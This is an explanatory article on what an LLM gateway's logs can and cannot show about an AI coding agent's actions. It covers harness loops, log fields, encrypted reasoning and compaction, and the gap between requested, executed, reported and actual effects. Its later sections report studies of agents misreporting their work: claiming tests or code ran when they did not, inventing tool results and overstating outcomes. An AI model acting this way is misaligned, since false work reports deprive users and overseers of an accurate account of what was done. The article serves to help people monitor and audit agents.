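# What an LLM gateway can and cannot observe of an AI agent's actions

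## How an agent works and where the gateway sits

An LLM gateway is a server that relays requests between an organisation's software and large language models (LLMs), such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, and can log what it relays. When the software is a chatbot, the log is close to a full record, because a chat consists of text sent to and from the model. An AI agent also edits files, runs programs and operates web browsers, and none of that activity passes through the gateway. The log therefore contains only the agent's exchanges with the LLM, and a reader has to infer the rest of the agent's work from them.

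An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly requesting the use of tools and reading the results. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as reading a file, querying a database or running a command. This software, called the harness, sends requests to the model, runs the tools and returns the results. People often use "the agent" to mean the model and harness together, but the distinction matters when someone has to work out which of the two caused an action, such as the deletion of a file.

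### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot access a disk or a network by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request, and another program carries out the operation.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps followed by Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own computer. The harness first assembles a request from general instructions, a list of tools, and a series of messages that ends with the user's task. The list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. The Codex shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness also adds facts about its surroundings, such as the current directory and the folders it may write to. It sends the request to the provider,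 the company whose servers run the model, and the provider returns a response. One request and its response make up a model call.

If the response is a message for the user, the loop ends. Otherwise it contains a tool-call request, which names a tool and the arguments to run it with. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram in a README file, and the model responds with the tool name `shell` and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's text. At this point the command is only text in the response. The harness reads it, runs the command on the user's computer and collects the output. This step is the tool execution, and any change it makes in the world, such as overwriting a file, is its effect. Printing a file has almost no effect. The harness then includes the output in the next model call as a tool result.

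An identifier ties each result to its request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the same arrangement for Claude. Each tool-call request carries an identifier, a tool name and an input, and the harness repeats the identifier when it sends back the result. One response may contain several requests, and Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

Codex treats each model call as self-contained, so the harness sends the history again every time. The second request repeats all of the first and adds the tool-call request and the result; the third repeats the second and adds to it in the same way. This helps anyone who keeps the traffic, because a late request in a session (all the model calls and tool executions that belong to one piece of work) normally contains nearly everything before it. But OpenAI's interface has an optional parameter that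 lets a harness refer back to an earlier response and send less. Codex did not use it when Bolin wrote, partly to suit customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Codex also replaces a conversation that grows too long for the model with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that stands in for the earlier conversation and that only the provider can read.

Some tools run on the model provider's servers rather than in the harness or elsewhere on the user's side. Anthropic runs web searches, web page retrieval and certain code this way, and a single request from the harness can trigger several of these operations before any response returns. The response lists what ran and what came back. The provider's software, not the model, does the harness's job for these tools. However, Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that its customers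 define and execute themselves, and the questions about evidence are harder for those tools.

### The gateway's place in the loop

The address to which a harness sends its model calls is usually a setting. An organisation that wants to use a gateway changes this setting from the provider's address to the gateway's. In Anthropic's description of this setup for Claude Code, its coding agent, the gateway checks the developer's credential, applies the organisation's rules on access and spending, and forwards the request to the provider under a second credential that the organisation holds. The response returns through the gateway. The harness and the tools it runs stay on the developer's computer.

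The gateway therefore carries all traffic between the harness and the model, but none between the harness and the tools. It also doesn't carry all of the harness's own internet traffic. Claude Code, for example, contacts Anthropic directly for version checks and downloads.

Organisations mostly install gateways to manage spending and access. Without one, Sobolik writes in *Efficient multi-provider agent environments with AI gateways*, each team builds its connections to model providers into its own code, which scatters the rules on spending, access and outages across many programs. A gateway offers one address for many providers. It can retry a failed request or send it to another provider's model, and it can issue each team a "virtual key" with a spending limit. Once a team reaches the limit, the gateway rejects its requests before they reach the provider. Such limits are more pressing with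 agents, because one badly configured agent can use up an organisation's quota within minutes. Sobolik works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software for these set-ups, but he acknowledges that a gateway adds another stop on the network and another service to maintain. A small organisation with few models may do as well with a shared piece of code.

Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) describes a large gateway installation. Cloudflare sells network services, including a gateway, and by its own count 3,683 of its roughly 6,100 employees were using AI coding tools in the spring of 2026. Its gateway handled 20.18 million requests and 241.37 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month, or about 12,000 tokens per request. Employees' machines don't store provider keys, because a server in front of the gateway adds the key to each request.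 The same server replaces the employee's e-mail address with a random identifier, so the gateway can attribute costs to individual users without identifying them. Cloudflare also lists 47.95 million "AI requests" over 30 days, more than double the gateway's figure. It is not clear what the larger number includes, so the gateway's count may not cover all of the company's AI requests.

The gateway's position also lets it log and filter traffic. Anthropic lists an audit log of every model request as a gateway feature, and Cloudflare offers to scan prompts and responses for passwords and other sensitive data, which coding agents routinely send along with source code. Because tool-call requests and tool results travel in the same messages as everything else, these functions also help reconstruct what an agent did to a computer, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

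A gateway that keeps the text of messages can record an agent's tool calls and their results. In Bolin's example, the second request contains the command `cat README.md` followed by the file's text. Fiddler AI's *Internal Coding Agent Monitoring* therefore goes too far when it claims that a gateway "cannot see the agent's reasoning, tool decisions, or the inbound context" behind them, though the claim is right for a log of only token counts and response times. Fiddler sells a product that joins gateway data with data from the harness, so it has an interest in presenting gateway data alone as inadequate. It later acknowledges that a gateway may log malicious instructions that arrive in a tool's output. Its better point is that such a log does not establish which piece of text led to which action.

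### Network proxies and the provider's servers

A gateway differs from the network proxies that many companies already use for outgoing web traffic in where the encryption ends. A harness normally reaches a provider over HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the two ends of the connection. If the connection goes through a proxy, the harness sends the proxy a CONNECT command with the destination's name and port, for example `example.com:443`, and the proxy opens a connection to that destination. The HTTP standard then restricts the proxy to "blind forwarding of data, in both directions", as quoted in *METHOD-CONNECT*, a compliance test for web servers. *Proxying HTTPS* explains that the proxy receives this data only in encrypted form. The proxy can therefore record that a computer contacted a model provider, when it did so and how much data they exchanged, but not the prompt or the tool-call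 request.

With a gateway, the harness connects to the gateway itself. The encrypted connection ends there, so the gateway can read the message in plain text. It opens a second connection to pass the message on.

An ordinary proxy reveals less about each connection than a gateway does, but it covers more connections. Anthropic notes that it sits between Claude Code and every server Claude Code talks to, including the gateway. If an agent downloads a file from a website, the proxy may record the website's name, while the gateway gets at most the text of the request to download it and whatever the harness reports afterwards. Some companies also run proxies that decrypt traffic. These work only on computers that trust the company's own root certificate, and Anthropic confirms that Claude Code accepts them once the certificate is in place. Such a proxy can read model traffic much as a gateway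 does, and other web traffic as well. It still can't detect a change to a file on the local disk, because that change produces no network traffic.

The provider's servers, at the far end, hold some information that never reaches the gateway in readable form. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server turns the incoming request into the actual prompt by deciding the order of the opening items and adding its own system message, which contains the highest-ranking instructions. The gateway sees the request only before this conversion. The model's reasoning, the working text it produces on the way to an answer, comes back to Codex as a short summary and an encrypted block. OpenAI's server can decrypt the block when the harness returns it with the next request, but the gateway can only pass it along.

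The provider knows less about the caller, though. A gateway forwards all its traffic with the organisation's shared credential, so the provider cannot tell from the credential alone which developer sent a request. And if an organisation uses several providers, each receives only some of the calls.

### The test-repair session

In an invented example, a developer has a program that adds up invoices, and one of its automated tests fails. She types, "The test for invoice totals fails. Repair it." The harness and all the tools run on her laptop, and the model calls go through her company's gateway. The agent needs four model calls, with three tool executions between them.

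| Event | Where it happens | Crosses the gateway? |
|---|---|---|
| **Model call 1.** The request holds the instructions, the tool list and the task. The response asks to read `total.py`. | Between harness and model | Yes |
| The harness reads `total.py` from the disk. | Laptop | No |
| **Model call 2.** The request adds the file's text as a tool result. The response asks to replace one line of the file. | Between harness and model | Yes |
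| The harness writes the changed file to the disk. | Laptop | No |
| **Model call 3.** The request adds the tool result "edit applied". The response asks to run `run_tests.sh`. | Between harness and model | Yes |
| The harness starts the script, and the script runs the tests. | Laptop | No |
| **Model call 4.** The request adds the tool result "14 passed". The response is a message to the developer: the test now passes. | Between harness and model | Yes |

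The gateway handles four requests and four responses. Because the harness resends the history, the developer's task passes through the gateway four times and the original text of `total.py` three times. A log that keeps the message text would let a reader follow a coherent account from complaint to repair.

The three executions are nevertheless absent from the log. The log contains the file's text because the harness read the file and then sent the text on. For the edit, it contains the request before and a two-word confirmation after, but not the write itself. For the test script, it contains only the script's name and the line "14 passed". Anything else the script did, such as starting programs or accessing files, is in the log only if the script printed it and the harness passed it on. Recording the executions themselves requires an observer elsewhere, such as a gateway for tools or the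 laptop's operating system.

If the session is honest and the harness works correctly, the log matches what happened on the laptop. Someone who has only the log cannot assume this, so the question is what the recorded requests and responses establish about the events between them.

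## What the gateway's log contains

A gateway can write one log record for each model call, so the test-repair session produces four records. The fields depend on the gateway's software and settings, but some field names are shared across gateways. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets standard names for monitoring data, has defined fields for model calls, and commercial gateways such as Snowflake's use them.

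### The record of one model call

The record below is for model call 2, in which the harness sends the text of `total.py` and the model responds with a request to change one line. Field names that begin with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. The others come from LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification*, which describes that gateway program's records. The values are fictional, and the example omits the labels that mark each message as the user's, the model's or a tool's.

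```json
{
  "startTime": 1791370801.2,
  "endTime": 1791370805.6,
  "user_api_key_user_id": "dev-0412",
  "user_api_key_team_alias": "billing",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model",
  "gen_ai.system_instructions": "You are a coding agent. ...",
  "gen_ai.tool.definitions": ["read_file", "edit_file", "run_command"],
  "gen_ai.input.messages": [
    {"type": "text",
     "content": "The test for invoice totals fails. Repair it."},
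    {"type": "tool_call", "id": "call_1", "name": "read_file",
     "arguments": {"path": "total.py"}},
    {"type": "tool_call_response", "id": "call_1",
     "result": "... return sum(i.price for i in items) ..."}
  ],
  "gen_ai.output.messages": [
    {"type": "tool_call", "id": "call_2", "name": "edit_file",
     "arguments": {"path": "total.py",
       "old": "return sum(i.price for i in items)",
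       "new": "return sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)"}}
  ],
  "gen_ai.response.finish_reasons": ["tool_calls"],
  "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 6200,
  "gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens": 5900,
  "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 140,
  "gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens": 60
}
```

The system instructions, or system prompt, are the standing directions the harness sends before the task. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the optional parts of tool definitions by default, because they can be large. A log may therefore contain a request for a tool without a description of what the tool does.

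The input messages contain the history so far: the developer's task, the model's request to read `total.py`, and the file's text. The harness read the file after model call 1, so the text appears in the input of model call 2, where the identifier `call_1` links it to the request. The edit request, `call_2`, is in the output. Its result, "edit applied", will appear only in the record of model call 3. If the developer closed the harness straight after the edit, model call 3 would not happen and the log would contain no result for `call_2`, even though the file had changed.

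OpenTelemetry also has a field for tool results, `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* puts this field in the record, or "span", of a tool execution, which is separate from the span of a model call. The conventions ask application developers to record tools that their own code runs. A gateway that relays only model calls receives a tool's result only as the harness put it into the next request. LiteLLM and Snowflake can also log calls made over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents, but only if those calls go through the gateway too.

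The stop reason, here `tool_calls`, is the provider's code for why the model stopped writing. Other common codes are `stop`, for a finished message, and `length`, for a response that reached its token limit. The codes vary between providers.

Of the 6,200 input tokens, 5,900 came from the provider's cache, so the provider did not have to process the same opening text again. The harness still sent that text, so a high cached count does not mean anything is missing from the log. OpenTelemetry includes cached tokens in the input total and reasoning tokens in the output total, so adding them to those totals counts them twice. LiteLLM's schema calls the totals `prompt_tokens` and `completion_tokens`, which are close to names that OpenTelemetry has since replaced. Snowflake warns that its cache fields are filled only intermittently, so a missing value is unknown rather than zero.

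The model call lasted 4.4 seconds, the difference between the two times, and the harness ran no tools during that time. LiteLLM has another field, `response_time`, which covers only the wait for the first token if the provider streams the response.

The identity fields describe the credential that authenticated the request. LiteLLM, for example, copies the user, team, project and e-mail address from the virtual key. If two developers share a key, or an intruder steals one, the log still shows the key's owner. The name of the calling program is weaker evidence, because the program supplies it and could give any name. Snowflake promises "authoritative usage attribution" on the grounds that its servers record the usage. That is fair for token counts and authenticated users, but its sample query groups calls by the user-agent header, which the calling program sets.

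LiteLLM also records whether a guardrail, an automatic check on the text of requests and responses, ran on the call. One of the five possible status values means the guardrail blocked or changed the content. If it changed the content, the harness and the provider have different versions of the text, and an investigator needs to know which version the log holds.

### Metadata logs and payload logs

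A metadata log keeps only the counts, times and identifiers from such a record. A payload log also keeps the text of the system prompt, the messages and the tool-call requests with their arguments. Answering most questions about an agent's actions requires this text.

| Question | Metadata log | Payload log |
|---|---|---|
| Whose key made the call, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Which model responded, what did it cost, and did the call fail? | Yes | Yes |
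| Did the response request a tool? | Often, from the stop reason | Yes |
| Which tool, and with what arguments? | No | Yes |
| What did the harness report about the execution? | No | Yes, in a later call's input |
| What text did the model have when it made the request? | No | The readable part |
| What did the tool change? | No | Only as far as the harness reported it |

For the test-repair session, a metadata log would show four calls from one key in quick succession, three of which ended in a request for a tool. The log could look nearly the same if the agent had deleted the failing test. Neither log would include the tool's name, because OpenTelemetry puts tool-call requests in the output messages, which count as content.

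Metadata is much more useful for questions about spending. When Snowflake compared its usage data with its providers' bills, it could not attribute nearly half of its early AI spending to anyone. It also found a billing error and got a refund. Neither finding depended on the text of prompts. OpenRouter, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, has also used metadata to study its traffic.

Organisations have good reasons not to keep payloads, which take up a lot of storage and can contain customer records, source code and passwords pasted by mistake. By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs. An organisation can opt in and attach the text to each record, but the conventions describe this as best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, they recommend keeping the text in a separate store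 and only a reference to it in the log. The organisation can then let more people read the metadata than the prompts.

Snowflake's gateway has one switch for capturing metadata and another for capturing prompts and responses. An administrator can turn content capture off at any time, and older records keep their text. If content capture was off during an incident, turning it on afterward will not recover the commands that the model requested.

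Payload logs can also have gaps. OpenTelemetry lets recording software filter or shorten messages, and a long session may exceed the storage system's size limit. According to LiteLLM, its standard record can be missing if the software fails to construct it. An investigator who finds no request to delete a file therefore has to check that the log contains every message in full.

### Encrypted and summarised reasoning

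Even a complete payload log can lack text that influenced the model, especially the reasoning that OpenAI withholds for the models it hosts. The response gives the number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and may include a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, about the older o3 and o4-mini models, says that users are shown only summaries for safety reasons.

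The Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for agents, also returns the reasoning in encrypted form when OpenAI is not storing the response, either because the harness has turned storage off or because the organisation has a zero-retention agreement. Harnesses used to have to request the encrypted block, but OpenAI now includes it by default.

In the example record, 60 of the 140 output tokens are reasoning. In those tokens, the model might have considered deleting the test and decided against it. The log would contain the edit request and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, which might not mention that the model considered the deletion.

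Later responses may also depend on the encrypted reasoning, because the harness sends it back. By default, models before GPT-5.6 receive reasoning only from the current turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user. GPT-5.6 models also receive the available reasoning from earlier turns by default. The response's `reasoning.context` field shows which setting applied, so a log reader can tell that the model may have had unreadable input.

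A model can also spend its whole token allowance on reasoning. The response then comes back incomplete and may contain no visible text, but the organisation still pays for the tokens. In the log, this looks like an expensive call that did nothing.

According to LiteLLM, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reports reasoning counts, as OpenAI's models do. The reasoning text itself is easier to get from an open-weight model, which an organisation can run on its own servers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how a server running the open-weight gpt-oss models can return the full reasoning in an ordinary text field. A gateway in front of such a server can log that field like any other part of the response.

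### Conversation history held by the provider

The example record contains the history because the harness resent it with model call 2. If a harness instead uses the optional `previous_response_id` parameter, which refers to an earlier response, OpenAI supplies the earlier messages to the model from its own servers.

If the test-repair harness worked this way, the request in model call 3 would need only the identifier and the result "edit applied". The developer's task and the text of `total.py` would not pass through the gateway again. But the token count would still include them, because OpenAI bills all earlier input in the chain as input tokens. The record would show more than 6,300 input tokens next to a two-word message. A log reader could infer from this mismatch that history is missing, but not what it contained.

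A gateway that logged every earlier call in full can usually rebuild the conversation, because each follow-up request includes the identifier of the previous response. This fails if the conversation began before logging did, or if some of its calls bypassed the gateway. OpenAI also offers conversation objects, which can hold messages, tool-call requests and tool results. A program can reuse such an object across sessions and devices, so one gateway may have handled only some of the calls that added to it.

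The provider's copy can sometimes fill the gap. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, but items in a conversation object are exempt from this limit. OpenAI's *Input Items* describes a request that lists the input of a given response. If the harness turned storage off, it has to send the history itself, and the gateway's log then contains the readable part of that history.

With OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, the harness has to resend the messages with every request, which makes the log easier to follow. However, OpenAI does not support function calling (its term for requests to use customer-defined tools) in that API with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so agents that use such tools with these models have to use the Responses API. OpenTelemetry cites agent sessions on AWS Bedrock, Amazon's model service, as another case in which the provider holds the history.

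### History compressed by the provider

When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. If a harness does this by asking the model for an ordinary written summary, the gateway can log the summary in readable form, but OpenAI's version of compaction produces an encrypted item.

A harness can call a separate compaction service, which takes the whole history and returns a shorter one. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the developer forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service keeps user messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool-call requests, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. A later request in the test-repair session would then include the user's message, "The test for invoice totals fails. Repair it.", but not the file or the edit.

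When the history passes a size the harness has set, OpenAI can also compact it automatically in the middle of a model call. The encrypted item arrives in the response, and the harness may drop everything before it from later requests, so the developer's own instruction can disappear from the readable input too.

Compaction does not erase the gateway's earlier records. Someone who has all of them can still read what the developer asked for and which tools the model requested, but not what the compressed version of the session preserved. For example, if the developer wrote "do not change the tax rates" early in a long session and the agent changed them after an automatic compaction, the log would contain the instruction and the later edit request. It would not show whether the model still had the instruction when it made that request.

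Automatic compaction can also hide a tool's definition. A harness may add tools partway through a session, and OpenAI saves those additions inside the encrypted item. In OpenAI's example, a model can keep calling a function named `lookup_ticket` after compaction even though the new request contains no readable definition of it. Anyone who checks tool-call requests against the tools listed in the same model call could wrongly conclude that the model invented the tool.

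OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and xAI offer this encrypted form of compaction, according to *Compact context*, from the documentation of another gateway, Bifrost. Bifrost rejects requests for encrypted compaction if they are meant for any other provider.

### Tools that the provider runs

In the test-repair session, the gateway receives a tool request in one model call and the result in the next. OpenAI explains that its Responses API can run this loop itself for tools that OpenAI hosts. The log then has a single record for what may be several searches and a calculation, and its account of those actions comes from OpenAI, which carried them out.

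How detailed that account is depends partly on what the harness requested. OpenAI lists optional additions to a response, such as the sources of a web search, the results of a file search and the output of code that the model ran. If the harness does not request the code output, even a payload log of everything the gateway receives may record that code ran on OpenAI's servers but not what it printed.

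A tool's name does not always show where it ran. OpenAI's shell tool can run commands either in a container (an isolated environment) on OpenAI's servers or on a machine that the customer controls. The tool's settings in the request show which, so an investigator can tell whether to look for traces on the developer's laptop. The response format also depends on which API the harness uses. For its own hosted shell, OpenRouter returns the tool-call request and each command's output as a pair of blocks in the Messages API format, which Anthropic designed. In the Responses API format, the run appears as a single kind of output item.

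OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an arrangement with even less need to report each step. The model writes a short JavaScript program, which OpenAI runs on its servers. The program can call several tools at once, repeat calls in a loop and choose the next step from the results. It can also keep intermediate results on the server, which is useful when a tool returns far more text than the model needs. If a program searched 50 documents with a hosted tool and returned one total, the log might contain the total but not the material it came from. The customer's own tools still run on the customer's side, in the customer's software.

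Metadata is unusually helpful for built-in tools, because providers charge for some of them. LiteLLM has a separate cost field for built-in tools such as web search and code execution, and Bifrost's usage data can include the number of web searches. A log containing only metadata may therefore show that a search took place, but it could not show that a harness had read a file. It also won't contain the search terms, which matter if the model put a customer's name in them.

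OpenAI's Responses API offers all the major features in this group, and Anthropic's API has hosted search and code execution. Many of these operations pose little danger to a developer's computer because they run elsewhere, but connections to outside services can be riskier. A request to OpenAI can include the address and credentials of an MCP server, and OpenAI's servers can then call its tools. If one of those tools changes a customer's record, the change happens within a single model call, and the developer's laptop never connects directly to the service. The gateway's log contains the provider's report of the call, but independent evidence of the change would have to come from the service that holds the record.

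## Requested, executed, reported, done: four different facts

The agent's edit of `total.py` in the test-repair session involves four facts that are easy to treat as one. The model generated a tool call to replace a line (the tool-call request). The harness wrote the new text to the disk (the tool execution). The harness sent the model "edit applied" in the next model call (the tool result). The file on the developer's laptop now contains the new line (the effect). A gateway's log supports each fact differently.

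A payload log contains the model's request and the text of the tool result. If the result reads "edit applied", the log proves that the harness sent those words, but the harness's report is the only evidence that they are true. A reader has to infer the execution and its effect from the request and the result. The inference is usually right, because harnesses mostly carry out models' requests and report the results correctly.

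Execution also differs from effect, because a tool can run exactly as requested without achieving anything. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person. A count of the requests would greatly overstate how many people heard from the agents. Similarly, Anthropic could not tell from its traffic whether trades that agents ordered took place.

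### The case for relying on the gateway

Some engineers and vendors consider the gateway the best place to watch agents. Callahan, in *Agent Observability Belongs at the Gateway*, puts the case most clearly. An agent may read files, write patches and run tests, but it "repeatedly returns to the model to decide what to do next", and each model call carries the task, the history and the tool results so far. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

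1. Every action of the agent starts as a tool-call request in a model's response.
2. Every tool result goes back to the model in the next request.
3. The gateway carries every model call and logs it in full.
4. Therefore the gateway's log contains the history of the agent's actions.

There are good reasons for this. The main alternative is the harness's own log, and Callahan is right that such logs can be missing, disabled or truncated, and differ between products and versions. An agent that can run commands on a laptop could also delete the session files there, but the gateway's copy is on another machine. And an organisation that wants to know whether any of its agents ever asked to read the payroll folder can search one gateway log much more easily than the files of a thousand laptops.

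Soto goes further in *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*. He writes for Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, and says a "properly instrumented" system could provide "end-to-end visibility" into both an agent's decisions and its actions. In such a system, the gateway also captures downstream actions and the resulting artifacts, all under a common identifier. But a gateway that only relays model calls never receives those events, so some other program would have to record them and send them in. Soto is therefore describing a combined record that includes the gateway's log. Callahan likewise calls the gateway in his own proposal "necessary, not sufficient" and accepts that it doesn't observe whether a shell command modified a file.

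Premise 3 may be false, since an agent may have another route to a model. Even if it holds, the first two premises don't establish the conclusion.

### What the harness does on its own

Premise 1 is true of the model, but the harness also does things that no model requested. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes hooks, which are programs that a user or administrator sets to run at fixed points in a session. A hook might run a style checker after every edit, or copy a shared repository to the laptop when a session begins. At most of these points, whatever the hook prints goes to a debug log on the laptop rather than to the model, so the gateway doesn't receive it. If the developer in the test-repair session had a hook that reformatted every edited file, `total.py` would contain changes that don't appear in the gateway's log. A saved prompt that she calls up by name can also contain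 shell commands for Claude Code to run.

Changes the harness makes without a logged request matter even if they aren't the agent's actions, because someone trying to find out what changed a file usually starts with the file. If she assumes that every change during the session came from a request in the log, she will blame the model for some changes the harness made.

Even if Premise 1 were true and every action started as a request, many requests would never become actions. Anthropic's list of hook events for Claude Code has separate events for the moment before a tool call, a permission request and a denial. If a hook blocks a command, the model receives the hook's message as the tool's error. A hook can also rewrite the arguments before the tool runs. The gateway then has the arguments the model wrote, but it has the rewritten ones only if the harness reports the change.

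The harness decides what goes back to the model. Anthropic recommends using hooks to remove or transform material in tool results before the model reads them, which is sensible if a result contains a customer's bank details. When a shell command prints too much text, Claude Code saves the output to a file and gives the model the file's path and a short preview. The model may never open the file. A hook that runs after a tool has finished can also stop the session, so that no later request carries the result to the model.

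So a complete gateway log records what the model requested and what the harness reported back to it. Whether that record matches what happened depends on the case.

### Cases in which the log and the events differ

The examples in this table are invented. In each one the payload log is complete and nobody has tampered with it.

| Case | What the log shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user refuses the action | A request to delete `old_invoices/`, then "user declined" | Nothing. The folder is still there. |
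| The harness alters the arguments | A request to email a report to all staff, then "sent" | A hook changed the recipient to a test address. |
| A command times out | A request to recalculate 1,000 invoices, then "timed out" | The script had already changed 400 of them. |
| The output is cut short | A request to run the checks, then 50 lines of passes | Line 212 of the full output was an error. |
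| The environment is simulated | A request to pay a supplier, then "payment accepted" | A program made up the reply and no money moved. |
| The session ends early | A request to delete a file, then nothing | The harness deleted the file. |
| A hook runs | Nothing | A formatter rewrote the edited file. |

A refusal is the easiest case to identify because the harness normally reports it, but a metadata log would still count it as another response that ended in a tool request. If the user refuses by closing the program, no result follows and the log ends with an unanswered request. The log ends the same way if the harness deletes the file and then crashes, so an unanswered request doesn't show whether the file was deleted.

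The timeout is dangerous because "timed out" can be misread as "did not happen". If the model repeats the request and the second run succeeds, the log will show one failure and one success, even though the script has processed 400 invoices twice. That is harmless if the script only recalculates totals, but expensive if it charges customers.

Cut output also causes trouble in real sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors, with a command that kept only one kind of line from the output. That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, because the linter can print this line and still list errors. A careful reader of a payload log could have caught this, since the filter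 was part of the command the model requested. If the harness cuts the output instead, the request may show no sign of it.

Sometimes the result is complete and true but concerns the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues also describe an agent that submitted a fix to a live service and announced that production was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the result named an older version of the code, which was still running, and the new version had not yet started. Someone who reads only the word "healthy" will make the same mistake as the agent.

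Developers often train and test agents in simulated environments, some of which use a language model to write the tool results. Yang and colleagues report that one such simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, learned to add assurances of success to its results, which raised its scores from the models that judged it without making its predictions more accurate. At a gateway, a simulated result can have the same form as a real one. To know whether a supplier received any money, an investigator has to find out how the tools were configured for that session, or ask the bank.

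### What a missing request proves

A gateway's log is much more useful for refuting an agent's claims than for confirming them. Suppose the model in the test-repair session had skipped model call 3 and told the developer, "I ran the tests and they pass." A model can run tests only by requesting it. If the log contains every model call of the session in full, and no response contains a request that could have run the tests, then we can conclude without looking at the laptop that the model did not run them.

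The inference depends on a few conditions:

- The log has to cover the whole session, including the model calls of any other agents to which the main one handed work.
- No request in the log may be one that could have run the tests indirectly, since a script can do more than its command line shows.
- The claim must not concern a tool that the provider runs, for which the place to look is the provider's list of operations in the response.

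A hook might also have run the tests after the edit without the model requesting it. That information could have reached the model only in text that the harness sent through the gateway.

False claims of this kind became widely known in April 2025, when Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code. The researchers talked to it themselves, used another model to automate more conversations, and searched the transcripts for false claims. They found that o3 often claimed to have run code, sometimes on a laptop it said it owned, and defended these claims with elaborate excuses when challenged. A complete record of one model call would have been enough to refute such a claim, because the request lists the tools available to the model.

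o3 is an old model now, but the behaviour has not disappeared. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a case in which the instructions told Gemini 3 Flash to call a verification tool before it went on. The model called no tools at all and made up the results.

The arguments of a request can show that an agent's claim is false, just as a missing request can. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) records an email in which an agent wrote that it had attached a handbook, although its tool call included no attachment. In another session in the same study, an agent was supposed to take a snapshot of a booking page after clicking on it. It took none, said it could see the reservation details, and then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and flight numbers. A payload log would show the clicks followed by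 the two calendar requests, with no snapshot requests in between.

Even when an agent has run its code, the order of runs and edits can matter. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, six reports on newly created agents contained claims that the record did not support. Four included a claim that code worked or that the agent had verified it, although the code or the part in question had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. A log reader can look for this pattern by checking whether any edit comes after the last test.

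A payload log also lets a reader compare a tool's result with the model's response to it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) used 1,024 test items in which the model had to call a tool and the tool always returned something unusable. With instructions like those of a deployed product, 14.10% of responses were dishonest by the paper's definition, meaning that the model either stated a value the result could not support, or declined to answer and blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. The rate fell to 0.87% when one added sentence required the model, before answering, to write whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. An invented value is visible at the gateway because both the unusable result and the answer pass through it.

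### How often agents' reports are false

Few studies separately measure how often agents claim actions they never took. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs in 18 runs of each of 14 model and harness combinations. He counted the runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. Because Parikh reports a single count for all three behaviours, false claims about tests may be rarer than these numbers suggest.

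Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent. The growth is not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone, so part of it may come from a shift towards command-line agents, which misreport more. The logs often did not show why the agents misreported, and about 48% of the cause labels for these episodes were "cannot determine".

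Those figures include only reports that a developer challenged. To measure how common false reports are overall, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from public coding sessions and checked each against the preceding conversation and tool records. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was contradicted or not supported by those records.

They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated which actions the agent had taken, or when. In 235 (69.3%), the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Users probably notice a broken button more readily than a test that never ran, so the sample may undercount invented actions. Even so, the strongest inference from a gateway's log seems to apply to a small part of the problem.

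An agent that overstates its results has typically done real work. In one of the sessions, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its startup with a stand-in for the plugin's host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The log of such a session would contain a real request and an accurate result, and a reader would have to notice that the test was too narrow to support the agent's claim.

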